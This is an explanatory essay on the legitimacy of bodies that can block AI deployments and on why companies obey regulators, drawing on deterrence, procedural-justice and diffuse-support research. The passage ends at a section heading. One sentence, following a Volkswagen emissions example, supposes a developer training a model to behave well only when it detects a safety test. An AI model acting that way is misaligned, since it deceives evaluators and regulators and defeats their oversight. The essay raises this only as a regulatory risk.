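# Legitimacy and compliance with AI oversight bodies that can block deployments

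## What it means to block an AI deployment, and what it means to obey

A blocking body is an institution that can prevent, suspend or reverse the release or use of an AI model. Regulators, courts and company boards can all be blocking bodies. Their decisions mainly affect developers, the companies that train and release AI models. The stakes are highest for frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time. Deployment includes launching a model publicly, selling access to other businesses, and letting the model work as an autonomous agent outside a test environment.

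Bodies that can block AI deployments usually have little power to force compliance. They have few staff compared with the companies they oversee, and no police of their own. In older fields, courts annul the acts of elected governments and aviation regulators ground profitable aircraft despite the same weakness, and the losing side usually complies. AI has at least one case that looks similar. On 12 June 2026, the developer Anthropic received a US government letter at 5:21 pm and disabled its two most advanced models for all customers the same day, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). But a national government has plenty of force in reserve, so compliance in that case is easy to explain. It is harder to know whether a company would comply with a similar letter from a small agency or its own board.

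### Forms of blocking power

Blocking powers differ in who may act, what they must show, and what happens if nobody acts. The last is easy to overlook, but it can decide the outcome when an agency is slow or short-staffed.

The weakest form is advice with publication. An expert body tests a model, tells the developer what it found and publishes some of the results. Nobody has to act on the findings, so the body has no standard of proof to meet, and if it stays silent the release goes ahead. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, works this way. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that it has no statutory mandate and tests only the models that companies choose to submit. This would not count as control under the definition in *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026),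 which requires identifiable people who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and interrupt the action while that can still change the outcome, and who answer for failing to do so. The definition is strict, since an embarrassing publication can change a company's plans, but it distinguishes influence from a power to block.

A pre-release review is a required or optional examination of a model before its release. Under a licensing rule, the developer must show that the model is safe enough and cannot release it until the reviewer approves. Under a notification rule, the developer can launch unless the reviewer objects, and the reviewer must have grounds to do so. The US federal scheme of June 2026 is weaker than either, since it offers a voluntary 30-day window and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates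 Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). A review also needs a standard for passing. Schwab and colleagues counted 136 provisions on the evaluation and verification of AI across their sample and found that most of those that call for a test specify neither the threshold nor the conditions for failure. Without these criteria, it is hard for a reviewer to justify a refusal or for a developer to tell whether it was fair.

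A stop order is a command to halt a deployment that is planned or under way. It shifts the burden of proof to the oversight body, which must show danger. If nobody acts, the model keeps running. California's government proposed such a power in November 2026. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, state officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans lose control, and the order would bind immediately, before any court review. The same package would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Such a cap would restrict development as well as deployment.

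A recall withdraws a model after its release. When a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can cut off every user at once. When the developer has published the weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model, anyone may hold a copy, and Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that there is then no company for a supervisor to work inside. The benefits of a recall also have to outweigh the losses to people who already rely on the model. In June, Anthropic argued that a narrow flaw should not be cause for recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, as reported in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*. Those losses increase the longer the oversight body delays, because reliance on the model grows.

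A court injunction is a judge's order, backed by penalties for contempt. Judges do not open cases on their own initiative, so somebody with a right to sue must first do so. To win a preliminary injunction in the United States, the plaintiff generally has to show that it is likely to win at trial and that it faces harm that money could not later repair. The judge also weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest. An injunction ranks above an agency's order because a court can suspend the agency's order too. Under the Californian proposal, a developer could ask a judge to suspend an agency's order.

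A veto inside the company has the widest reach, because a chief executive or a board can stop a model at any stage, even one no outsider has heard of, on whatever evidence the company's own rules accept. It is also the easiest power to remove, since the company that grants it can usually rewrite it. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask who inside a developer can stop a deployment, rather than only recommend a stop or request a delay. Their model is the rocket launch, where a controller asks every station in turn and a single "no-go" holds the countdown. In an ordinary corporate hierarchy, by contrast, the product ships if the safety team says nothing. As of October 2026, they could find no laboratory that had described who outside the company could stop anything.

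Older supervisors combine several of these powers and use them in order of severity. A bank supervisor begins with a question, moves to a warning and then an order, and can finally withdraw the licence. Rosenbacke and colleagues write, figuratively, that supervisors use the milder powers a thousand times for each use of the strongest. They give the example of FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, which had broad powers over Credit Suisse and used many of them, but never the strongest. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want evidence that somebody has used or tested a power to stop before they will count it as a real power.

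### Who has to obey

A stop order usually names one developer, but it works only if many other people cooperate. The developer's leaders decide whether to comply, and its engineers carry out the decision. An order can also target staff directly, as the June order did when it barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the two models. Investors have money at risk during every week of delay. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic entered compute agreements worth up to 517 billion dollars in the eleven months to August 2026. With that much committed, investors may push the developer to comply quickly to protect the business, or to fight the order.

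An order that binds only the developer may leave a working copy of the model with a cloud provider that hosts it and resells access. Business users carry part of the burden too. After the June order, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) told developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to establish the nationality of AI users. The lawyer Tam, in *United States*, advises companies to set up ways of suspending an AI system's autonomous functions. Many may find this difficult, because an organisation cannot switch off an agent that it does not know about. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 82 per cent of organisations found AI agents running that nobody had approved, though they treat the figure as rough, and a vendor of control tools commissioned the survey.

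The government that created a blocking body must also accept its decisions, which is awkward when ministries depend on the model or a president regards the developer as a national asset. Other states must accept them too. Schwab and colleagues studied jurisdictions that host no frontier developer and so must govern models built elsewhere, by companies they can neither license nor tax. Even the strictest rules in their sample differ. The European Union presumes that a model carries systemic risk once its training exceeds 10^25 computing operations, while South Korea sets its threshold at 10^26 and adds two conditions. A model whose training falls between those thresholds is subject to the heavier European duties but is outside the Korean class.

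### Compliance, defiance and circumvention

Compliance means doing what the body decided, in substance as well as form. A developer can comply with a block while disagreeing with it, and can reject a particular block while accepting that somebody may block its models. Anthropic obeyed the June order and disputed it in the same statement, calling it a misunderstanding and criticising the process. MeriTalk also quotes the company as saying that the government should have the power to block unsafe deployments under a transparent and fair statute.

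Defiance is open refusal to carry out a decision. The clearest recent AI example also involves Anthropic, though the demand came from a military customer, the Pentagon, and not from a blocking body. Anthropic said it would not allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Donald Trump then ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company, the defence secretary labelled it a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic filed two lawsuits alleging illegal retaliation.

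Circumventing a decision means escaping its effect without openly refusing to comply. Smugglers who carry advanced AI chips into China, for example, try to hide their breach of US export controls instead of contesting the rule. Developers can use less conspicuous methods. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a contract may give an outside supervisor authority to stop a model but define the triggers so narrowly that they never apply. The developer would then comply with every clause while escaping the contract's purpose.

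Some of these categories are easier to count than others. Defiance gets reported in the news, but successful circumvention leaves little trace, so a high recorded rate of obedience may partly reflect poor detection. Schwab and colleagues recorded 127 prohibitions on AI uses, capabilities or outcomes, and 56 per cent of them do not mention who would notice a breach.

### Legitimacy as a belief and as a right

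People obey partly from fear of penalties and partly from self-interest. The German sociologist Max Weber thought that neither motive gave rulers a stable basis, and that lasting authority also depends on people believing that the ruler is entitled to command. He distinguished three grounds for that belief: tradition, a leader's charisma, and legality. A new AI agency can rely only on legality, which means people must believe that valid rules gave the agency its powers.

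Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, follows the British political theorist David Beetham and defines legitimacy as a widespread belief, among those subject to power, that its exercise is rightful or justified. Beetham himself looked beyond people's opinions to whether power-holders follow established rules, whether they can justify those rules by beliefs they share with the ruled, and whether the ruled show consent through their actions. Here, legitimacy means the belief among those subject to a body that it has the right to decide. When this belief persists through decisions that people dislike, it forms part of what political scientists call diffuse support.

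Good results do not automatically produce this belief. Abiri's main evidence is social media, where platforms gave far more people a means to publish but still provoked a long dispute over why a few firms should set the rules for public speech. This evidence is an interpretation of recent history, not a measurement. It supports only the limited claim that good performance is not enough, and does not show how much a record of competence helps.

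A body has normative legitimacy if it in fact has the right to decide, whatever people believe. People can believe in a body that lacks this right. Investors trusted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's signature on the accounts of the energy company Enron as an independent verdict, while Enron was paying the firm millions. A new agency can have the right before many people believe in it. An elected legislature may give it a clear mandate, fair hearings and judicial review, which on most democratic theories establishes its right to decide, even if hardly anyone subject to it has heard of it. Designers of an AI regulator can establish its right to decide by statute, but they still depend on other people to believe in it.

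### Overruling a company and overruling a majority

A body that blocks an AI deployment may have most voters on its side, and in the United States this looks likely at present. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, while the president opposes binding regulation. An agency with the power to block deployments would thus overrule a company, and perhaps a president, in line with what the public says it prefers, and its main task would be to withstand money and political pressure.

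An agency needs a different defence for overruling a majority than for carrying out the majority's wishes, and it could do both within a week. If it withdraws a popular model because of a danger that users cannot see, it needs a reason why the preference of the people it acts for should not settle the matter. That reason could be a risk to third parties or a commitment that voters made earlier through their legislature. Support for safety rules in general does not show that people would accept losing a tool they use every day.

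### Who can stop a model in December 2026

Few public bodies can block an AI deployment under a law written for that purpose. Schwab and colleagues examined 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills in twenty jurisdictions, with data to 30 July 2026, excluding the United States, China and all defence matters. Of the nine bodies they classed as dedicated AI regulators, five have no enforcement powers. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI models, but only the European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Union, can act on its findings. In the United States, state laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Tam wrote in late November that congressional proposals for mechanisms to suspend or shut down dangerous systems had not yet become law.

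| Place | Who | Power to stop a model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any developer | Its own leaders | Yes, for its own models | Rosenbacke and colleagues |
| European Union | European AI Office | Yes; it supervises models after release and can impose fines | Schwab and colleagues |
| United States, federal | Government, through export controls | Case by case, as in June 2026; no general shutdown statute | MeriTalk; Tam |
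| California | State officials | None yet; proposed in November 2026 | UA.News |
| United Kingdom, Canada, Germany, India, Australia | National AI safety or security institutes | None | Schwab and colleagues |
| United Arab Emirates | Two public bodies created for AI | Some enforcement powers | Schwab and colleagues |
| Kenya | AI Commissioner's office | None yet; the office exists only in a bill | Schwab and colleagues |

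Legal powers are an imperfect guide to what companies do. Schwab and colleagues recorded the powers that each body holds on paper, not its staff or budget, and their interviews found cases where weak instruments had strong effects. A Japanese expert told them that companies treat ministry guidance as an instruction to obey, although Japan has no binding law on general-purpose AI. In the Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks its licence. According to an expert on Chile, industry at first resisted a consumer agency's recommendation on AI transparency, but chatbots on Chilean commercial sites now identify themselves as AI. Each account rests on one or two informants. The threat to the licence is an obvious explanation for the Emirati case, but fear of a penalty explains much less in Chile, where the agency had issued only a recommendation.

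## Why companies obey regulators: penalties, interest and a sense of duty

Researchers who study regulation try to explain why companies obey bodies that threaten their licences, and why some companies, like those in Chile, follow a non-binding recommendation. Economists start with what a company stands to lose by disobeying, while political scientists and psychologists argue that people also obey because others do, or because they think the authority is fair. Most of the evidence comes from taxpayers, motorists and small businesses. An AI developer with tens of billions of dollars in revenue differs from all of them, so it is uncertain how far the findings apply.

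### The deterrence model

In the economic theory of deterrence, a firm obeys an order when it expects to lose more by disobeying than it would gain:

G < p × F + L

G is the gain from disobeying, which for a developer is the profit from running a model it should have switched off. The authority punishes the firm with probability p, and F is the size of the punishment, usually a fine. L covers losses beyond the official penalty, such as customers who leave, staff who resign, and licences that other authorities withdraw.

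The probability p is the chance that a regulator detects a breach multiplied by the chance that it then punishes the firm. If the regulator detects half of all breaches and punishes half of those, p is a quarter, and a $20 million fine has the same expected cost as a guaranteed fine of $5 million. Managers act on their beliefs about these quantities, so a regulator deters firms somewhat more when they overestimate how often it inspects.

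### A fine of 20 million dollars a day

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to shut down a system after a serious incident. A company that violated such an emergency order could pay up to $20 million a day, or up to $2 million a day for other violations. The bill was still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

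Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed 65 billion dollars. That figure is unaudited and projects recent sales over a full year. It equals about 178 million dollars a day, so the maximum fine is about 11 per cent of one day's revenue. The bill covers only companies that earned at least 500 million dollars from the technology in the previous year. A company at that minimum earns about 1.4 million dollars a day, so the same fine is about 15 times its daily revenue.

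The calculation changes if the order stops only one of a company's models:

| Annual revenue of the firm | Share of revenue that the order stops | Revenue at stake per day | Maximum fine compared with that revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $65 billion | All | $178 million | 11% |
| $65 billion | A quarter | $45 million | 45% |
| $65 billion | A tenth | $18 million | 112% |
| $500 million | All | $1.4 million | About 15 times |

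Revenue also overstates what a developer gains by defying a shutdown order, because shutting down a model saves the cost of running it. If the order stops all sales, the fine alone outweighs the gain only when the developer keeps less than about 11 cents of each dollar of revenue after running costs. But a developer with large fixed commitments, such as long contracts for computing power, may fear a shutdown more than its profits suggest.

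Under its AI Act, the European Union can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, or 15 million euros if that is higher. Three per cent is about 11 days' revenue, or 1.95 billion dollars for the firm with 65 billion dollars in turnover. The American penalty would take 98 days of defiance to reach that amount. A large developer therefore risks a bigger immediate loss in Europe, but the American fine keeps growing for as long as the firm disobeys.

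Both figures are maximums. The American department could impose a penalty only after giving the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing. It would have to consider how culpable the company was, whether it had broken the rules before, and whether it had tried in good faith to comply. A developer that openly refused an order it sincerely believed unlawful might argue for a much smaller penalty.

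Even so, paying the fine would not entitle a rich developer to disobey. The department could refer the case to the Attorney General, who could sue for a court order, and a judge can raise the penalties for contempt until the company complies. Business customers might also leave a supplier whose product the government had declared dangerous. These costs are part of L, and for the largest developers they probably matter more than the fine.

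### Evidence on whether penalties deter companies

If the model is right, managers who expect heavier punishment should run more compliant organisations. Braithwaite and Makkai tested this prediction in Australian nursing homes in *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (1991), which they described as the first quantitative study of the question for organisations. The federal government had introduced 31 standards of care for the homes after a series of scandals. Inspection teams of at least two people spent an average of six and a half hours in each home and rated it on every standard.

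The researchers interviewed the chief executives of 410 homes. They asked how likely the government was to discover six continuing breaches, how likely each of five sanctions was to follow, and how severe each would be. For every sanction they multiplied the three answers, as the model requires, and then added the results. The total had almost no relationship with compliance. Its correlation was 0.02 with the homes' own ratings and −0.01 with the inspectors', where zero means no relationship and one means a perfect one. A single factor, the perceived chance that the state government would detect breaches, had a weak positive correlation of about 0.1, but it was no longer significant in the full model.

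Braithwaite and Makkai then tried eight ways to find support for the theory. They looked separately at managers who owned their nursing homes, at profit-making homes, at executives who had thought about the legal consequences, and at executives who did not much believe in the standards. Expected punishment still explained almost none of the variation in compliance.

The result does not show that the homes would have behaved the same without any penalties, because the study compared more and less fearful managers who all faced similar sanctions, and the average home already scored 26 out of 31. The study also lacked good data on G (what a home saved by falling short), and a minority of the executives admitted they were guessing at the probabilities.

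The median executive rated losing the operating licence as 16 times as severe as being prosecuted and fined 2,000 dollars. This fits the idea that permission to operate matters more to a firm than a modest payment, though a fine that small would worry few businesses.

Reviews that combine many studies provide somewhat more support for penalties, though the evidence is uneven. Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) found 265 eligible studies of laws, inspections and punishments aimed at companies for their review, *Corporate Crime Deterrence*. They sorted the results into 40 possible categories and had enough data to calculate an average effect in 19. Most of the averages pointed towards less offending, but few were statistically significant, and in some categories offending rose. Studies with weaker designs were more likely to report that an intervention worked, which suggests that part of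 the apparent benefit comes from poor methods.

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, 2016), a later meta-analysis of 80 effect sizes from 58 studies, found that regulatory policy, which includes inspections, was the only single strategy with a significant deterrent effect on companies, and that this effect was inconsistent. Studies of several measures used together found a consistent reduction in offending. *In Search of Donald Campbell*, an essay on the meta-analysis, stresses regular inspections and varied sanctions and remedies. For an AI regulator, this research supports hiring people who can examine models and having several ways to respond more than it supports raising the maximum fine.

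### Compliance as a bargain

A developer asked to pause a release will want to know whether its competitors must pause too. The political scientist Margaret Levi made this concern central to her theory of quasi-voluntary compliance, developed in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) to explain why people pay taxes. In her account, taxpayers comply when they believe that the government will keep its side of the bargain and that other taxpayers will pay as well. She calls this compliance quasi-voluntary because most people choose to pay, but the government punishes those it catches cheating.

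Besides deterring violations, punishment reassures people who are already willing to comply. Rorie, Simpson and colleagues, in *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Corporate Offending and Beyond-Compliance Behavior* (2018), cite research on environmental regulation that reached the same conclusion. When a regulator punishes a company for cheating, its competitors regain confidence that deceit brings no advantage, and managers who already comply feel confirmed in their choice. A developer that obeyed an order blocking its model while a rival openly ignored a similar order would have reason to feel foolish, even if it agreed that both models were dangerous.

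The regulator must also keep its promises. *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1996), a second paper on the nursing homes, quotes a New Jersey inspector who explained that homes seldom appeal against a ban on new admissions because they know it will end once they fix the problem, so they put their effort into the repair. A stop order on an AI model could work the same way if it named the test the model must pass and the regulator lifted the order promptly once the model passed. This would be difficult for a danger that nobody yet knows how to measure or fix.

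### The ladder of sanctions

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite turned the idea of conditional cooperation into a strategy for regulators. They recommend that a regulator start with persuasion and escalate only when a company fails to respond. Their pyramid of measures rises from discussion to the loss of a licence, as a bank supervisor's powers do, with civil and criminal penalties in between. When the company cooperates, the regulator moves back down.

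The strategy accounts for managers' different motives. A company that made an honest mistake can correct it after a conversation, and the regulator avoids offending people who wanted to comply anyway. A company that looks for every advantage learns that stalling leads to harsher treatment. The gentle steps depend on the severe ones, because companies can easily ignore persuasion from a regulator with no further powers.

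Representative Ted Lieu of California, who sponsored the Kill Switch bill, has complained that US officials lack such a ladder of responses for AI. In his view, the government had to improvise with trade law, which let it choose only between doing nothing and a shutdown with worldwide effects. His bill would have the department consider milder steps, such as slowing a system down or disabling one capability.

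The finding on combined measures supports a mixed approach but does not confirm the theory of escalation, because a regulator can combine inspections, advice and fines without applying them in any particular order. Escalation also takes time, since the regulator must see how the company responds before taking the next step. That delay may be acceptable when a nursing home keeps poor records, but if an AI model is already helping someone build a weapon, the regulator may have to start with its strongest measure.

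A legal minimum might also discourage companies from doing more. In the magazine Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, predicted that developers would meet the mandated standard and stop there instead of competing on safety. No evidence from AI supports his prediction, and environmental regulation has produced examples on both sides. Rorie and colleagues describe plants that cut pollution far below the legal limit, some because their managers thought it right, and others because they expected stricter rules or wanted customers to see them as green. Self-interested companies may stop making the extra effort when it no longer benefits them.

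### Fair procedure and the duty to obey

People often obey laws even when they are unlikely to be caught. The psychologist Tom Tyler argues that people feel a duty to comply when they believe an authority has the right to decide. In his theory, this belief depends mainly on procedural justice, the perceived fairness of how the authority makes and enforces its decisions, and less on whether a person wins or loses.

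Rorie and colleagues list six elements of procedural justice from Tyler's work:

- **Voice:** the person can put their side of the case, and the authority considers it.
- **Consistency:** the authority treats similar people alike and does not change its approach from one day to the next.
- **Impartiality:** it decides on the facts and tries to avoid bias.
- **Accuracy:** its methods are open and objective, and use the best information available.
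- **Correctability:** another authority can put mistakes right.
- **Ethicality:** it treats the person with respect.

CPHLR's *Mechanisms of Legal Effect* (2023), a guide for researchers in public health law, gives a shorter version with two parts, a fair decision, which requires voice and neutrality, and fair personal treatment, which requires trust and respect. For a developer, a fair hearing might mean a chance to explain its test results to people who understand them, and evidence that the regulator would apply the same standard to a competitor.

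Tyler's best-known evidence comes from telephone interviews with 1,575 Chicago residents in 1984. His team asked about their views of the police and courts and how often they broke everyday laws, such as speeding, littering and shoplifting laws, then interviewed 804 of them again a year later. People who felt more obliged to obey the law reported breaking it less, even after Tyler allowed for how likely they thought they were to be caught. Among those who had dealt with the police or courts between the interviews, fair treatment influenced their later views more than a favourable result did. The second interview helps to show which attitudes came first. However, the residents reported their own offences, and those who saw themselves as law-abiding may have overstated both how obliged they felt to obey the law and how often they obeyed it.

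In *Motivation for Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (2001), Søren Winter and Peter May used survey data to study how far Danish farmers followed agricultural and environmental rules. A sense of duty and other people's expectations had about as much influence as the calculation of costs and penalties. Knowing what the rules required was also critical. Unclear requirements could therefore weaken compliance with AI regulation, where many provisions call for a test without saying what counts as a pass. Farmers run businesses, but they usually make the decisions and bear the consequences personally, so these results are still close to findings about individuals.

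### Fair treatment of regulated organisations

Makkai and Braithwaite ran a more direct test in their 1996 paper, using a second round of nursing home inspections, mostly 18 to 20 months after the first. Inspectors returned to 341 of the 410 homes, and 238 of these still had the same chief executive. The researchers asked those executives how fairly the inspectors had treated them, then tested whether reported fairness predicted an improvement in compliance. Their main analysis covered 192 homes.

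Neither overall fairness nor expected punishment predicted improvement. The only element of fairness that did was the executives' sense that they had some control over the process, for example because inspectors took notice of what they said. Praise from inspectors also predicted improvement. Each additional point on the praise scale went with an improvement of about 0.6 points on the 31-point compliance scale.

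The effect of control might also arise because executives with more influence talked the inspectors into higher ratings without improving the care. Makkai and Braithwaite consider this possibility, but note that independent inspectors who rated the same homes agreed very closely, which would be unlikely if persuasive managers could easily change the scores. An AI developer would have more opportunity to influence its examiners, since it often knows more about the model than they do.

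Fair treatment had a much clearer connection with satisfaction. The combined measure of fairness had a correlation of 0.54 with the executives' opinion of the inspection programme, compared with 0.15 or less for the inspection results. Regulated firms can therefore approve of a regulator's procedures without complying any better. That approval could still help an AI regulator if it makes companies less likely to lobby for the regulator's abolition, but the study did not measure political support.

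Trust between inspectors and managers may also help. *Trust and Compliance* (Braithwaite, 1994) found that nursing homes' compliance improved more where trust was present. But inspectors were more distrustful of homes already at risk of slipping into poor care, so the link may partly reflect their good judgement about which homes to trust.

Unfair punishment can do damage that a regulator does not see. The director of an American nursing home association told Makkai and Braithwaite that a manager who resents a fine will take the money from food or medical supplies and blame the government for the result. An AI developer that considered a penalty unjust could similarly obey the regulator's order but cut its safety research or share less information with the regulator.

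### Doubts about procedural justice

Surveys cannot easily show that fair procedure causes people to comply. An experiment in Queensland, Australia, came closer. Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues randomly assigned 60 police breath-testing operations for alcohol to one of two approaches. At half of them, officers used a script to explain why they were stopping cars, ask for drivers' views and thank them. At the other half, officers carried out the usual brief test. Drivers who heard the script rated the police as fairer and said they were more willing to cooperate. These results came from questionnaires that about 13 per cent of drivers returned, and the researchers did not observe whether anyone later drove more safely.

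Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford ran a similar trial in Scotland, published in 2015, that did not reproduce the benefit. Drivers who met officers using the new approach were slightly less satisfied than the comparison group, and their general view of the police did not improve. Later discussions with the officers suggested that managers had introduced the trial badly and that some officers resented it. The poor result may therefore be due to how the trial was run rather than to a flaw in the theory, but it also shows that a regulator cannot create a reputation for fairness by giving its staff a script.

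In a 2017 review of the wider research, Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep accepted that people who think the police treat them fairly also tend to regard the police as legitimate and obey the law. But they found little evidence that changing how officers behave changes compliance. A person's upbringing or neighbourhood could produce the same pattern, as could the fact that people who break the law have more unpleasant encounters with the police. In a 2019 meta-analysis, Glenn Walters and Colin Bolger found that people who believe in the law's legitimacy are more likely to comply. Pooling dozens of studies makes this relationship more certain, but it cannot remove a source of bias that most of them share.

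In *The Irrelevance of Legitimacy* (2016), the political theorist Xavier Marquez argues that the concept of legitimacy explains little because it is a single label for many different reasons for obedience. People may obey because they expect everyone else to, because open dissent is risky, or because obedience has become part of how they present themselves. In his view, "legitimacy" adds nothing to the explanation once researchers have identified these reasons, and saying that people obey a body because it is legitimate can be nearly circular.

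Obedience alone is weak evidence that a company considers a regulator legitimate, because the company may be obeying to avoid penalties or to serve its own interests. When a developer complies with a stop order within hours, an observer learns almost nothing about what its leaders believe. The evidence is stronger when researchers measure the sense of obligation separately and then compare it with behaviour, as Tyler did in Chicago. Researchers could do the same for AI by asking developers' staff, before a regulator gives any orders, whether they think it has the right to block a model.

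### From individuals to companies

Any sense of duty in a company belongs to its executives, lawyers and engineers, who may disagree. Braithwaite and Makkai give several reasons to doubt the simplest model of corporate deterrence, in which senior managers notice a legal risk, compare it with the benefit to the firm and instruct their staff accordingly. Executives may protect their own interests, or feel more loyalty to their profession or colleagues than to the firm. They also may not know that middle managers are breaking the law. The researchers chose to study nursing homes partly to avoid these problems, since the homes had about forty employees on average and a director with direct control over the staff. A frontier developer is much larger and has more layers of management.

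This difference could make penalties either less or more effective for large developers. Deterrence failed in the type of organisation that the simple model should have fitted best, which suggests it may also fail in larger ones. But nursing directors are healthcare professionals who may give little thought to sanctions. A large developer employs lawyers and finance staff to calculate such risks, so penalties might influence its decisions more.

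Rorie and colleagues tested Tyler's theory on people who make decisions inside companies. They sent letters to environmental professionals and managers in the United States, and about 12 per cent of them, 717 people, replied. Each participant read short scenarios in which a manager broke an environmental rule or did more than the law required, and estimated how likely they would be to do the same. The researchers randomly varied details such as the company's profits and whether a supervisor had given the instruction. In 38 per cent of the answers about offences, participants admitted at least some chance that they would break the rule.

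People who believed in obeying the law even when it conflicts with their own idea of what is right were less willing to ignore a regulator's compliance order, but this belief made no significant difference to whether they would release toxic waste or mislabel it. Beliefs about legitimacy also did not predict who would do more than the law required. Rorie and colleagues conclude that legitimacy matters when managers deal directly with a regulator, and much less when they follow general rules out of its sight.

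A stop order on an AI model is a direct instruction, so it resembles the one situation in which the sense of duty made a difference. This is encouraging for an AI regulator, but the evidence is only what people said they would do in an imaginary case. The survey also asked whether participants valued fair procedure, not whether a regulator had treated them fairly.

Instructions from a supervisor had a strong effect in the opposite direction, making participants more willing to ignore a compliance order or mislabel waste. So an engineer who respects the regulator may still help the company evade it. Engineers can also make evasion hard to detect. Volkswagen's software allowed some diesel cars to pass emissions tests even though they produced up to forty times the permitted pollution on the road. A developer could in principle train a model to behave well only when it detects a safety test.

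Employees' loyalty to their profession can also help the regulator. Study participants were less willing to ignore an order when they expected informal penalties, such as disapproval from people around them. Many AI researchers move easily between employers, so a company that defied a well-founded safety order might lose staff it could not quickly replace. Surveys of employees in other industries suggest that people follow their organisation's rules more readily when they consider its internal procedures fair. How a developer treats its own safety team may therefore affect whether a regulator's order reaches the people who must carry it out.

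Executives have more reason to comply when they are personally liable. A fine falls mainly on shareholders, while an individual who wilfully violates US export controls can go to prison for up to 20 years. An executive who would risk the company's money may be unwilling to risk prison, and a company lawyer would probably advise against it. None of these pressures applies to the developer's customers. When Italy's privacy regulator had ChatGPT blocked in 2023, many users reached it through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location.

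## Diffuse support: why people accept decisions they dislike

Customers can evade a block, as many of ChatGPT's Italian users did, and voters who resent it can press politicians to abolish the body that imposed it. Courts have the same problem when they overturn a popular law. According to political scientists, people accept such rulings partly out of a loyalty to the court that outlasts any single decision. The most closely studied example is loyalty to the US Supreme Court.

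### Easton's reservoir

In *A Systems Analysis of Political Life* (1965), the political scientist David Easton distinguished specific support, which is approval of an institution because of its recent decisions, from diffuse support, which is loyalty that does not depend on liking those decisions. He compared diffuse support to a reservoir of goodwill that satisfied people fill over many years and the institution draws on when it has to disappoint them. A court without diffuse support has to keep pleasing people, but one with plenty of it can make several unpopular decisions in a row before many people question its right to decide.

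Ten years later, when commentators were describing a crisis of confidence in Western governments, Easton (1975) refined the distinction in *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support*. Specific support responds to what officeholders do, or what people believe they do. Diffuse support concerns what the institution is and stands for. It includes belief in the institution's legitimacy and trust that it will act well even when nobody is watching. Easton also distinguished diffuse support from compliance.

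The two kinds of support are hard to separate in practice. *Dynamics of Political Support-Alienation* used interviews with the same West Germans in 1974 and 1976 to test whether people acquire their loyalty to the political system when young and keep it regardless of how the system performs. The data did not support this, since loyalty responded to how satisfied people were with performance. Easton's theory can accommodate the result, because he expected long experience of good or bad decisions to raise or lower diffuse support. But it means that diffuse support does change, only more slowly than approval, and researchers have to find out how much more slowly.

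### Measuring loyalty instead of approval

Pollsters often ask how much confidence people have in the leaders of the Supreme Court. *Measuring attitudes toward the United States Supreme Court* (Gibson, Caldeira and Spence, 2003) used a 2001 national survey to check what the answers measure. It found that stated confidence reflects both short-term and long-term judgements, but depends more on satisfaction with the Court's current performance. A fall in confidence may therefore mean only that people disliked the latest rulings.

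Their alternative is to ask what people would be willing to do to the Court. Somebody who dislikes its rulings but would not abolish it, or take away its power to decide certain cases, has diffuse support. James Gibson has continued to use questions of this type. Gibson (2024), in *Do the Effects of Unpopular Supreme Court Rulings Linger?*, asked Americans whether they agreed with three statements, which in substance were:

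- If the Court began making many decisions that most people disagree with, it might be better to abolish it.
- Justices who consistently make unpopular decisions should lose their posts.
- The Court should be less independent, so that it listens much more to what the people want.

Each respondent answered on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Gibson averaged the three answers into an index from 0 to 1, where disagreeing with the statements counts as support. The index averaged 0.55 in February 2023.

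The result depends heavily on which questions are asked. *A Single Case, Lasting Consequences* (2026), a set of research slides, reports a 2024 survey of 3,224 people in Arizona, Colorado, Nevada, New Mexico and Utah that used five questions. On a scale where higher numbers mean more support for the Court, respondents averaged 0.59 on the question about abolition, only 0.28 on the question about term limits for justices, and 0.40 over all five. A person can favour term limits as an ordinary democratic reform and still accept every ruling, so asking about many reforms may understate loyalty. The gap between this 0.40 and Gibson's 0.55 also doesn't show that support fell between 2023 and 2024.

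### Where the loyalty comes from

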